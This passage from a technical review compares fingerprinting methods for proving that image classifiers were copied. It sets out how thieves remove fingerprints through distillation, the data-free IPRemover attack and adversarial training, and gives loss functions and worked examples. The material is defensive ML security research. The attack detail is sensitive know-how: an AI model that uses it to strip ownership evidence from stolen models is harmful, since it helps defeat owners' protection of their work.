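| Distilled copies | 20 | 20 |
| Independent models | 120, ten architectures | 120, six architectures |
| Queries per test | 20 to 100 advised | 200 |
| AUC of the paper's own method | 0.596 | 0.927 |
| AUCs of shared rivals | 0.461 to 0.598 | 0.709 to 0.899 for three of the four |

The last row is the most informative. IPGuard, UAP, ADV-TRA and AKH appear in both comparisons. None of them exceeded 0.598 in the first, but one reached 0.899 in the second. The methods hadn't changed, so either the copies and independent models were easier to tell apart in the second comparison, or the extra queries helped. IrisFP scored at most 0.028 higher than the best of these four, and AnaFP scored 0.002 lower. Measured this way, the gap between IrisFP and AnaFP is about 0.03 instead of 0.33, but nobody has yet run them on the same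 copies.

Some of the differences could account for part of the shift. More queries give steadier matching rates, and Geng and colleagues found that IrisFP's overall AUC for a small Fashion-MNIST network rose from 0.838 with 20 queries to 0.963 with 200. In the IrisFP evaluation, three of the six architectures among the independent test models also appeared in the reference set used to choose fingerprints, compared with two of ten for AnaFP. IrisFP also keeps the fingerprints that best separate distilled copies from independent models, whereas AnaFP uses distilled copies only to estimate $\varepsilon$. This selection could improve IrisFP's results but not those of the methods it was compared with.

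The transfer set, which neither paper describes, is a likelier cause of the rivals' better scores. If students were trained on the owner's images in the AnaFP tests and on other images in the IrisFP tests, the IrisFP students would have inherited more from their teachers. This is a guess, and the students' architectures, which both papers describe only as "same or different", could matter just as much.

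The scores depend on the protected model's architecture. On Tiny-ImageNet, three of the rival methods scored between 0.326 and 0.466 against students of a ResNet-18, so independent models usually matched more fingerprints than the copies did. Against students of a MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, the same three scored between 0.799 and 0.820. An owner can't predict from a score on one network how well a fingerprint will work on another.

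### Full probabilities or the top label only

An owner who worries about distillation through an API can return only the top label. One might expect this to produce copies that are worse at their task and harder to recognise. Liu and Zhong (2025), in *Misclassification-driven Fingerprinting for DNNs Using Frequency-aware GANs*, tested ten fingerprinting methods against both kinds of copy. The protected model was a VGG16, and they divided each training set between owner and thief, so the thief's pictures were new to the teacher. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In each pair of AUCs below, the first is for copies trained on probabilities and the second for copies trained on labels:

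| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.41 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| MarginFinger | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Zest | 1.00 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.96 |
| SAC-m | 1.00 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.94 |
| Dataset inference | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| Liu and Zhong's method | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

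Zest fits simple linear models to a network's behaviour around chosen pictures and compares those linear models. SAC-m compares the correlations between a network's outputs for different pictures. Liu and Zhong's method trains a generator to add small frequency changes to ordinary pictures so that the protected model misclassifies them.

On traffic signs, three methods recognised copies trained on the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing, or worse, on copies trained only on its labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, copies trained on labels were at least as easy to recognise as those trained on probabilities. A plausible reason is that the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and each one makes it more like the teacher. From correct labels, it learns nothing that an independent model wouldn't also learn. Classifiers get traffic signs right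 most of the time, but are wrong far more often when there are 200 classes.

A language model's fingerprint can also transfer to a student that sees only the teacher's top labels. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the AUC for a student rose from 0.31 to 0.88 after the student trained on 2,472 of the teacher's multiple-choice answers.

MarginFinger, an earlier method by Liu and Zhong, scored 1.00 on CIFAR-10 in their tests and 0.554 in the AnaFP tests. Liu and Zhong trained only five copies per attack, which makes a perfect score easier to get but can't explain such a large gap. The divided training set may explain it, because it makes the student depend on the teacher's outputs for images the teacher wasn't trained on.

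Dataset inference looks for signs that a suspect model has learned from the owner's training data, instead of comparing labels at chosen points. A student might acquire this knowledge indirectly from its teacher. The results in the table are uneven. More seriously, *Holmes* (2025) reports that dataset inference misclassified a ResNet-18 and two VGG16 networks as stolen, although they had been fine-tuned on different datasets and none was derived from another.

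### Fingerprints that pass to copies only

If only some of a teacher's quirks pass to its students, an owner can train some students and look for the quirks they inherit. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) describes a fingerprint built this way. Many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they fool networks other than the one they were made for. Lukas and colleagues looked for examples that transfer to copies of a model but not to independent models, and called them conferrable.

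The owner first trains two groups of networks. The surrogates $\mathcal{S}$ learn from the source model's labels, and the references $\mathcal{R}$ learn from the true ones. Let $\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{M}, x; t)$ be the share of a group $\mathcal{M}$ that gives input $x$ the label $t$. The conferrability score is

$$\mathrm{Confer}(x; t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{S}, x; t)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{R}, x; t)\big)$$

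An input scores 1 if it fools all the surrogates and no reference network, and 0 if it fools every network or none. For CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 surrogates and 18 reference networks, all ResNet-20s, and kept only inputs that scored at least 0.95. If a single surrogate is not fooled, the score is at most $17/18$, or 0.944, so an input qualifies only if it fools every surrogate and no reference network.

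Random search would seldom find such inputs, and the score can't guide a gradient search because it counts votes. Lukas and colleagues replace the votes with averaged probabilities. $\mathrm{Surr}(x)$ is the average output of the surrogates, $\mathrm{Ref}(x)$ that of the references, and a combined model multiplies them class by class:

$$M_E(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Surr}(x)\,(1 - \mathrm{Ref}(x))\big)$$

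They randomly switch off 30 per cent of the outputs during the search, a standard guard against overfitting called dropout. Starting from an ordinary picture $x_0$, they look for a slightly altered picture $x'$ that makes this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \max_t M_E(x')_t \;-\; H\big(M(x_0), M(x')\big) \;+\; H\big(M(x'), \mathrm{Surr}(x')\big)$$

Here $M$ is the source model and $H$ is cross-entropy, which is large when two sets of probabilities disagree. The first term favors inputs for which surrogates assign some class a high probability and references assign it a low one. The second pushes the source model's output away from its output on the original image, and the third keeps the surrogates in agreement with the source model. The search also limits how much each pixel value can change.

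This limit sets the balance between robustness and uniqueness. At a limit of 0.01, new surrogates gave the expected label to 85 per cent of the inputs, and new references did so for 42 per cent. At 0.15, the figures were 98 and 75 per cent. Scores on the 36 networks used for the search had been nearly perfect, so much of the separation between surrogates and references did not carry over to new networks. Lukas and colleagues thought searching with a larger group of networks would help.

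The main test used 100 fingerprints and a perturbation limit of 0.025. On ten new surrogates and references, conferrable examples reached an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. IPGuard's fingerprints matched 17.61 per cent of the time on surrogates and 16.29 per cent on the independent references, so retraining had removed nearly all the evidence of copying. Conferrable examples matched about 30 percentage points more often on well-trained surrogates than on well-trained references.

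The fingerprint also held when the copies had other architectures and when thieves had only the top label. A harder test on 100 classes of ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with tiny pictures, gave these matching rates:

| Network | Distilled copy (%) | Independent model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 97 | 47 |
| ResNet-56 | 99 | 50 |
| DenseNet | 90 | 47 |
| VGG19 | 76 | 34 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 97 | 61 |

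Every copy scored above every independent model, though the VGG19 copy was only 15 points ahead of the independent MobileNet-V2. The independent models' high rates come partly from similar classes, since any network is more likely to misclassify an altered cat as a dog than as a truck. Geng and colleagues object to the method because examples made to transfer often cause independent models to be flagged as copies.

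Lukas and colleagues found that copies distilled on CINIC matched more fingerprints than copies distilled on CIFAR-10, though they were 2.16 points less accurate. CINIC has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but adds images from ImageNet. The result supports the idea that students inherit more of the fingerprint when the images are unfamiliar to the teacher. This would make the fingerprint harder to remove for a thief, who probably doesn't have the owner's data.

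Three attacks weakened the fingerprint. It withstood attackers who had true labels for up to half of the images, but Lukas and colleagues do not claim that it holds above that share. Distilling into a network pretrained on ImageNet32 removed it, provided that the transfer images came from CIFAR-10. Such a network passes 80 per cent accuracy within one epoch, and the researchers suspect that it stops learning before it picks up the teacher's quirks. Adversarially training the student also removed the fingerprint.

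Yang and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, and Liu and Zhong all left conferrable examples out of their later comparisons, so the method's perfect AUC is still based on ten copies made by its inventors. Other tests have confirmed IPGuard's failure. Its AUC against distilled CIFAR-10 copies was 0.63 in the 2019 tests, 0.60 in Liu and Zhong's and 0.559 in the AnaFP comparison.

AnaFP and IrisFP still train copies in advance, but with fewer networks. For IrisFP on CIFAR-100, the AUC over all attacks rose from 0.792 with one pirated and one independent reference model to 0.918 with twelve of each, which supports the 2019 expectation that larger groups help. AnaFP performed poorly on distilled copies even though its pool included distilled surrogates, which suggests that having such surrogates isn't enough unless the owner also uses them to select fingerprints.

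### IPRemover

All the distillation methods so far were ordinary engineering that happened to weaken fingerprints. *IPRemover* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version designed to defeat them. It needs no real images, because the attacker regenerates training data from the stolen model.

In the first stage, the thief trains a generator $G$, a network that turns random noise $z$ into pictures. It has to produce pictures that the stolen model $P$ assigns to randomly chosen labels $y$:

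$$\min_{G}\; H\big(P(G(z)),\, y\big) + \sum_{l} a_l\, \ell_l$$

Each $\ell_l$ measures how far the mean and variance of the generated images' features at batch normalisation layer $l$ are from the values stored there. The stored values describe the original training data, so matching them makes the generated images resemble that data. The attack needs the stolen model's weights to obtain these values. To keep the images varied, the thief starts a new generator for each small batch and draws the coefficients $a_l$ at random. The thief also discards any image that the stolen model labels wrongly. For CIFAR-10, the attack used 5,000 generated images per class, as many as in the real training set.

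In the second stage, the thief trains a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. The third stage distils the stolen model into it, but with a mixed teacher:

$$\mathrm{Loss} = H(q, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KD}_T\big(q,\; w\,p + (1-w)\,r\big)$$

Here $q$ is the student's output, $p$ the stolen model's, and $\mathrm{KD}_T$ the distillation loss at temperature $T$. The second teacher, $r$, simplifies the student's own prediction by giving a fixed high probability to its top class and dividing the rest equally among the others. Suppose the stolen model's probabilities are 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse, the student predicts cat, and $r$ is 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With $w = 0.5$ the target becomes 0.785, 0.145 and 0.07. Cat still has the highest probability, but the gap between dog and horse, which helps identify the stolen model, shrinks from 0.15 to 0.075.

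Zong and colleagues tried this on MetaFinger, a method that creates noisy inputs which only the protected model and its copies should classify correctly. The protected model was a CIFAR-10 network with 90.92 per cent accuracy. They set the threshold at 62 per cent, the highest matching rate among three honest networks that had started from ImageNet weights. Each row below averages three copies:

| How the thief made the copy | Accuracy (%) | Matching rate (%) | Copies detected |
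|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation on traffic signs | 85.32 | 85.33 | 3 of 3 |
| Plain distillation on CIFAR-100 pictures | 89.37 | 98.67 | 3 of 3 |
| IPRemover, no real data | 82.98 | 44.33 | 0 of 3 |
| IPRemover, 1% of the training data | 84.59 | 39.67 | 0 of 3 |
| IPRemover, 5% of the training data | 87.40 | 33.00 | 0 of 3 |

Under plain distillation, students that had never seen a CIFAR-10 image still inherited nearly all of MetaFinger's evidence, far more than one would expect from the AnaFP scores. MetaFinger trains its fingerprints with a KL divergence much like the distillation loss, which may help students inherit them. The unfamiliar images probably help too, and something similar happens in language models. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a student inherited the owner's mark when only 5 per cent of its training examples came from the subject area that the mark covered.

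Adding real labelled images to IPRemover raised its copies' accuracy and lowered their matching rate, so the copies didn't evade detection merely because they were worse classifiers. It is less clear which part of the attack caused the evasion, because plain distillation and IPRemover used different images and different teachers, and the table has no result for plain distillation on the generated images.

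Zong and colleagues also report success against IPGuard and DeepJudge, which measures how close two models' outputs are on adversarial examples. The IPGuard result adds little, since ordinary distillation already defeats IPGuard. On traffic signs, the copies matched 6 per cent of IPGuard's fingerprints, more than the 3 per cent matched by the closest honest model. The researchers still count this as an escape because an owner couldn't rely on such a low threshold. That is reasonable, especially as they set the threshold with only two honest models.

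### Is IPRemover performance-preserving?

Without real data, the CIFAR-10 copy lost 7.94 points of accuracy, and its error rate nearly doubled from 9.08 to 17.02 per cent. With 5 per cent of the training data, the loss was 3.52 points. Neither copy meets the 3-point limit that Cao and colleagues used. The second copy meets the 5 per cent limit used in some watermark research, and both meet a rule that requires 90 per cent of the original accuracy. In the IPGuard and DeepJudge tests, the stolen CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 93.25 per cent and the data-free copy had 83.71 per cent, which is slightly too low to meet even the 90 per cent rule.

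I would not call the data-free attack performance-preserving in the sense of the other attacks in the literature.

Plain distillation on CIFAR-100 images lost only 1.55 points of accuracy and meets all of these limits, but MetaFinger detected all three copies. No attack in these tests both kept the accuracy and escaped detection, though the one using 2,500 real labelled images came closest.

Whether the loss of accuracy matters also depends on the thief's alternatives. Someone with no data can't train a classifier honestly, so a copy with 83 per cent accuracy may be worth having. Someone with 2,500 labelled pictures could train a network on them without the stolen model, but the comparison by Zong and colleagues doesn't include such a network, so it doesn't show whether the 87.40 per cent was worth the theft.

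## Adversarial training

A distilled student loses a fingerprint because it is never trained on the part of the input space where the fingerprint lies. In adversarial training, the thief targets that region directly: he generates adversarial examples, gives each its correct label, and trains the stolen model on them. Engineers use the same procedure to protect models against images altered to fool them, so a copy that has gone through it doesn't look suspicious.

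Madry and colleagues published the standard form of the method in 2017. It trains the weights $W$ to solve

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \rho}\; \mathrm{Loss}\big(f_W(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ is its true label, and $\delta$ is a change to the image that alters each pixel value by at most $\rho$. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss small under that change.

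In practice, one training step goes like this:

1. The thief takes a batch of pictures with their true labels.
2. For each picture, projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful change. It moves every number in the picture a small distance $a$ in whichever direction raises the loss, trims anything beyond the limit, and repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\rho,\,\rho]}\Big(\delta + a\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}}{\partial x}\Big)\Big)$$

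3. The thief feeds the altered pictures to the network and updates the weights so that it gives the true labels.

Tests on stolen models usually start from the stolen weights and mix the altered pictures with ordinary ones, to keep the copy accurate on the photographs that customers send. Geng and colleagues generate the altered pictures with PGD, add them to the clean ones and train on the combined set. If each picture has one altered counterpart, the loss is

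$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(f_W(x),\,y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(f_W(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

### Why it hits fingerprints

A fingerprint made from an adversarial example identifies a copy by the wrong label $y^*$, whereas independent models should output the true label $y$. Adversarial training uses similarly altered images labeled $y$, so it trains the copy to behave like an independent model on the inputs meant to distinguish them.

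The thief doesn't need to know the secret inputs for adversarial training to work. The copy starts out identical to the protected model, so the thief searches for harmful image changes on the same network the owner used and will tend to find similar directions. The thief may also start from the same images, since AnaFP and IrisFP both build their fingerprints from the owner's training images, which some thieves will have.

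The updates are also much larger than in fine-tuning, where the error on a picture that the network already classified confidently was only about 0.00017. If an altered picture gives the wrong class a lead of 3 logits over the right one, the network puts about 95 per cent of the probability on the wrong class. The error on each of the two classes is then about 0.95, more than 5,000 times larger. The update raises the logit of $y$ and lowers that of $y^*$, the worst case that AnaFP's lower bound allows for.

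### One fingerprint, before and after

A toy model illustrates the change. It sorts pictures into frogs and trucks using two numbers, $a$ for the overall shape and $b$ for the fine detail. It labels a picture a truck if the score $a + 4b$ is positive and a frog if it is negative.

The owner's fingerprint is an altered frog image with $a = -0.7$ and $b = 0.3$. The protected model gives it a score of $-0.7 + 1.2 = 0.5$ and classifies it as "truck". An independent model with the score $2a + 2b$ gives it $-0.8$ and classifies it as "frog".

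The thief has a different frog picture, with $a = -0.9$ and $b = -0.1$, which the copy scores at $-1.3$. With $\rho = 0.3$, the most harmful change raises both numbers by 0.3, to $-0.6$ and $0.2$. The score becomes $0.2$, and the copy gives "truck" a probability of 0.55. The gradient for each weight is this probability times the input, so $-0.33$ for shape and $0.11$ for detail. With a learning rate of 1, the weights move from 1 and 4 to 1.33 and 3.89. Repeating the step on the same frog gives:

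| Steps | Weight on shape | Weight on detail | Fingerprint's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | truck |
| 1 | 1.33 | 3.89 | 0.24 | truck |
| 2 | 1.63 | 3.79 | 0.00 | on the boundary |
| 3 | 1.89 | 3.70 | −0.22 | frog |

After three steps of adversarial training, the copy no longer matches the fingerprint, although the thief never saw the fingerprint. The thief's own frog now scores $-2.08$, further on the correct side than before. Three steps of ordinary fine-tuning on the unaltered frog would have left the fingerprint at 0.16, which the copy would still classify as a truck.

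### When a copy matches less often than a stranger

Fine-tuning can gradually remove a fingerprint. If the copy ends up looking like any independent model, the AUC is about 0.5. Adversarial training can push the AUC below 0.5.

Some adversarial examples transfer between models, so independent models match some fingerprints by accident. An adversarially trained copy resists altered images better than an ordinary network does, so it makes fewer of these shared mistakes.

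Suppose three adversarially trained copies have matching rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and three independent models have rates of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.30. The copy has the higher rate in only two of the nine possible pairs of a copy and an independent model, so the AUC is about 0.22. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 doesn't help, because the owner would then flag all three independent models along with the three copies.

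Adversarial training can remove almost all of a fingerprint made of conferrable examples, which are chosen to transfer to copies but not to independent models. Lukas and colleagues trained students from scratch on the protected model's labels, using adversarial training with PGD. The fingerprint had survived ordinary distillation, judged against a threshold of 75 per cent, but the adversarially trained students matched only 15 per cent of it. That is far below the match for independent models, which was more than half, and close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten classes.

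Treating an unusually low matching rate as a sign of theft would be unsafe, because an honest company may also train its model adversarially for security, and that model would probably match few fingerprints too. The independent models in the AnaFP and IrisFP tests had ordinary training, so neither set of results shows how often an owner would wrongly accuse such a company.

### Scores in the IrisFP tests

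Geng and colleagues tested five fingerprinting methods against 20 adversarially trained copies of each protected model. The table gives the AUCs, including those for two further architectures:

| Protected model | Dataset | IPGuard | UAP | ADV-TRA | AKH | IrisFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.511 | 0.346 | 0.025 | 0.531 | 0.929 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.621 | 0.677 | 0.338 | 0.221 | 0.758 |
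| ResNet-18 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.612 | 0.716 | 0.158 | 0.203 | 0.816 |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0.067 | 0.946 | 0.475 | 0.837 | 0.704 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.316 | 0.411 | 0.173 | 0.488 | 0.545 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.481 | 0.412 | 0.214 | 0.727 | 0.978 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-100 | 0.208 | 0.723 | 0.632 | 0.656 | 0.886 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.550 | 0.735 | 0.871 | 0.832 | 0.960 |
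| MobileNet-V2 | MNIST | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.577 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.538 | 0.633 | 0.836 | 0.809 | 0.863 |
| ViT-B/16 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.606 | 0.762 | 0.901 | 0.853 | 0.939 |

The four older methods have an AUC below 0.5 in 16 of their 44 results. The lowest is 0.025, for ADV-TRA on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the copy scored higher than the independent model in only about 60 of the 2,400 pairs. ADV-TRA separated fine-tuned copies of the same network from the same independent models with an AUC of 1.000, so an odd set of independent models can't explain the low AUC. The adversarially trained copies must have lost their matches.

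ADV-TRA's particular weakness fits the explanation above. Geng and colleagues found that it catches most pirated models but also flags many independent ones. If independent models often match its fingerprints, a pirated copy that loses most of its matches will match less often than they do. This would be less likely with a method whose fingerprints independent models almost never match.

IrisFP has the best score in ten of the eleven rows, but it does little better than guessing on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and on MNIST with a MobileNet-V2. Both UAP and AKH beat it on MNIST with a ResNet-18. Some scores also vary a lot between the five runs. IrisFP's 0.816 on Fashion-MNIST has a standard deviation of 0.190, so its lead of 0.1 over UAP there may be due to chance.

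IrisFP also had an advantage over its rivals. Geng and colleagues selected its fingerprints using nine reference copies, three of which were adversarially trained with the same PGD recipe as the test copies, though with different seeds. A thief who uses another kind of perturbation, or a much larger $\rho$, might do better against IrisFP than these figures suggest.

Lukas and colleagues had proposed something close to this, suggesting that using adversarial training when generating conferrable examples might help the fingerprint survive it. IrisFP uses adversarially trained copies only to select fingerprints and set their thresholds. Even this limited use seems to help, judging by its scores, though the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the method's other features.

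### Why the AnaFP tests look so different

In the AnaFP tests, adversarial training was a much weaker attack. Yang and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.983 | 0.930 | 0.987 |
| UAP | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.931 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.742 | 0.886 | 0.907 |
| GMFIP | 0.711 | 0.721 | 0.914 |
| MarginFinger | 0.672 | 0.679 | 0.762 |
| AKH | 0.627 | 0.762 | 0.897 |
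| IPGuard | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.902 |

All scores are at least 0.6. ADV-TRA scores 0.742 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.025 in the other paper, for a ResNet-18 with the same training recipe. As with distillation, the same four researchers ran both sets of tests, so the gap probably doesn't come from interpreting the older methods differently.

The drop from fine-tuning to adversarial training is the most useful thing to compare, because it measures what the adversarial examples add. On CIFAR-10 the three methods for which both papers give comparable figures did as follows:

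| Method | AnaFP tests, fine-tuning | AnaFP tests, adversarial training | IrisFP tests, fine-tuning | IrisFP tests, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-TRA | 0.923 | 0.742 | 1.000 | 0.025 |
| UAP | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.809 | 0.346 |
| AKH | 0.848 | 0.627 | 0.921 | 0.531 |

Every method lost more in the IrisFP tests. The simplest explanation is that those tests used a harsher version of the attack, but the papers don't give enough detail to confirm it. Yang and colleagues don't name the method that produced their adversarial samples or give a limit on the size of the changes. Geng and colleagues name PGD but don't give the limit or the number of epochs.

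The size of the limit $\rho$ matters a great deal. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture change by $\rho$, the picture moves a Euclidean distance of $\rho\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\rho$. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\rho = 0.03$ allows a distance of about 1.66, and $\rho = 0.005$ allows only about 0.28. The invented AnaFP fingerprint in the earlier example lay 0.875 from its anchor. Training with the larger limit could produce pictures that far away, while training with the smaller one would use pictures well short of that distance and resemble ordinary fine-tuning.

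AnaFP's results are consistent with a mild attack. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.983 against adversarial training and 0.979 against fine-tuning, a difference within the variation between runs. IrisFP's AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.953 against fine-tuning but 0.758 against adversarial training, even though IrisFP, unlike AnaFP, had adversarially trained copies to prepare with.

AnaFP's design may also suit this attack better. Its easy anchors and its upper bound on $\tau$ should make matches by independent models rare, so a copy could lose many of its matches and still rank above nearly all independent models. That would help explain why AnaFP did better than its rivals on the same copies, whatever the strength of the attack.

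AnaFP's score of 0.983 against IrisFP's 0.929 isn't enough to conclude that AnaFP is better here. AnaFP would probably score below 0.983 in the harsher setting, but neither paper tests both methods on the same copies, so the size of the drop is unknown. An owner who expects a thief to use strong adversarial training has better evidence for IrisFP than for AnaFP on CIFAR-10, and weak evidence for any method on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18.

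### What it costs in accuracy

The toy model also shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy. For example, a picture of a frog might have a slightly truck-like shape, with $a = 0.25$, and frog-like detail, with $b = -0.1$. The original model gives it a score of $0.25 - 0.4 = -0.15$ and correctly classifies it as a frog. After the three adversarial steps, the score is $0.10$, and the copy classifies it as a truck. The training shifted weight away from fine detail because it was easy to tamper with, but only the detail identified this picture as a frog.

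How much accuracy a thief loses through adversarial training depends on the training procedure, and published figures differ. Peng and colleagues found a large loss when they tested UAP on pirated Fashion-MNIST classifiers. These classifiers were made by model extraction and had recovered about 85 per cent of the protected model's performance before the attack. Each round of adversarial training added 128 new examples made with DeepFool.

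Past 120 rounds, the copies' similarity to the protected model fell from 0.99 to 0.89, still far above that of the independent models. The gap closed only after 270 rounds, by which point the copies' utility had dropped by 0.17. Utility probably means accuracy here, in which case the loss is 17 percentage points and exceeds every limit that other researchers have set for a performance-preserving attack. Peng and colleagues conclude that a thief has to choose between a useful copy and one that escapes detection.

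In experiments by Lukas and colleagues, adversarial training removed the fingerprint from students that learned from CIFAR-10 images without reducing accuracy. These students averaged 89.75 per cent, compared with 89.30 per cent for the protected model and 89.22 per cent for plain distillation into the same architecture. Adversarially trained students that learned from CINIC averaged 88.15 per cent.

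Several differences could explain the gap. Conferrable examples in this test were limited to changes of 0.025 per pixel value, so a small shift in the boundary was enough to undo them. A universal perturbation has to fool the model on most pictures at once, which probably reflects a broader weakness that takes more training to remove. The 270 rounds also used only 34,560 adversarial examples, little more than one pass through the 30,000 or so images the protected model had trained on, so the copies may not have had time to recover. A thief who trained longer and mixed in clean pictures might have lost much less.

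Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used little compute to adversarially fine-tune a model. The model kept its accuracy, but its decision boundary moved mainly near 100 altered images, so a thief trying to move the boundary near secret fingerprints would have to use far more images.

Neither of the two largest comparisons, by Yang and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, reports the accuracy of its adversarially trained models, so the accuracy lost in the attack is unknown. This matters most for the lowest scores in the IrisFP tests, where adversarial training reduced ADV-TRA's score to 0.025. If those copies lost only 2 points of accuracy, the attack defeats ADV-TRA, but if they lost 10, few thieves would want them.

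Adversarial training also takes much more computing than ordinary fine-tuning. If PGD takes ten steps per picture, the thief computes ten gradients to find the change and two more to train on the clean and altered versions, while ordinary fine-tuning needs only one. At that rate, the 200 epochs in the AnaFP tests would take as much computing as 2,400 ordinary epochs, four times the 600 used to train the protected model. To use less computing than the owner did, the thief would need a much shorter run or a search that takes less computing. Even without that saving, the thief would avoid the owner's trial and error and end up with a model that is harder to fool than the stolen one.

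## How fingerprints are built to survive modification

A thief's changes move some parts of the decision boundary and leave others in place, and the owner doesn't know in advance which parts will move. AnaFP calculates how far past the boundary to place each fingerprint input. Other designs spread the evidence over many inputs, place inputs where the model scores all classes almost equally, try inputs out on altered models, or start from inputs the model misclassifies. Some come with a proof that small weight changes can't remove the fingerprint.

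### One perturbation for many pictures

UAP stands for universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that fools a model on most pictures. An ordinary adversarial example needs a new change for every picture. A universal perturbation $v$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr_x\big[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big] \geq 1 - \kappa, \qquad \|v\| \leq \xi$$

where $\kappa$ is small and $\xi$ limits the size of the change. The perturbations that Peng and colleagues used worked on more than 80 per cent of pictures.

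A universal perturbation, a single change that alters a model's output on many pictures, can exist because the decision boundaries near different pictures face in similar directions. Copies inherit these directions. Peng and colleagues computed many universal perturbations for each of their Fashion-MNIST models and measured how strongly they pointed along the protected model's main directions. The difference from the protected model was about a third as large for copies as for independent models.

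An owner can't compute a universal perturbation for a suspect model without its weights, so the test checks whether the protected model's perturbation also works on the suspect:

1. The owner sorts the training pictures into 100 clusters by their features in the protected model's last layer, and takes one picture from each.
2. The owner sends each picture to the suspect twice, with and without $v$.
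3. An encoder, which is a small network, turns all the outputs into one vector.
4. The owner measures the cosine similarity between this vector and the protected model's.

Peng and colleagues trained the encoder on five copies and five independent models, so that it gives copies similar vectors and independent models different ones. The method's AUC was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard. All the copies came from model extraction. When they replaced the universal perturbation with ordinary ones of about the same size and retrained the encoder, it separated copies from independent models less cleanly, so the encoder alone doesn't explain the result.

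UAP has done worse in other people's tests, with an overall AUC of 0.732 on CIFAR-10 in the IrisFP comparison. It also depends heavily on keeping the perturbation secret, because an attacker who learns it can subtract it from the owner's queries (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*). The perturbation is fairly easy to learn, since the test sends each picture twice and the difference between the two versions is always $v$, so a thief who logs queries could look for such pairs.

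### Trajectories across several boundaries

Xu and colleagues' own method, ADV-TRA, replaces each fingerprint with a chain of points that crosses several boundaries. It starts from an ordinary picture $x_0$ and moves towards a target class $t$ in $l$ steps:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - s_i\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}(x_i, t)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

With a fixed step size, the chain might reach a nearby boundary in two steps and a distant one in forty. ADV-TRA adjusts the step sizes $s_i$ so that the chain always crosses the boundary on step $l$, with each step somewhat shorter than the last. It then uses the same step sizes in reverse order to move the chain an equal number of steps past the boundary. The last point becomes the starting image for a move towards another class. With two steps on each side and ten boundaries, the chain has 40 points.

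The owner sends all 40 points to the suspect model and counts how many get a different label than in the protected model. The chain matches if fewer than half differ. Suppose a thief's changes flip 14 of the 40 labels, while an independent model differs on 30. Scoring each point separately would give matching rates of 0.65 for the copy and 0.25 for the independent model. Scoring the points as one chain gives rates of 1 and 0, the widest possible gap. On CIFAR-10, the average share of differing labels was between 0.03 and 0.39 for the various kinds of pirated copy, and above 0.71 for every kind of independent model.

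The same rule can also work against the owner. If a copy differs on 22 of the 40 points, the chain counts as a complete miss, even though 18 matching labels might be more than any independent model would produce.

Xu and colleagues compared five methods on copies made by fine-tuning, pruning and adversarial training, with these AUCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
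| IPGuard | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Conferrable examples | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| UAP | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ADV-TRA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The table leaves out the weakest method, which used plain adversarial examples. The second row is an outside check on conferrable examples, which had a perfect AUC when their inventors tested them on distilled copies.

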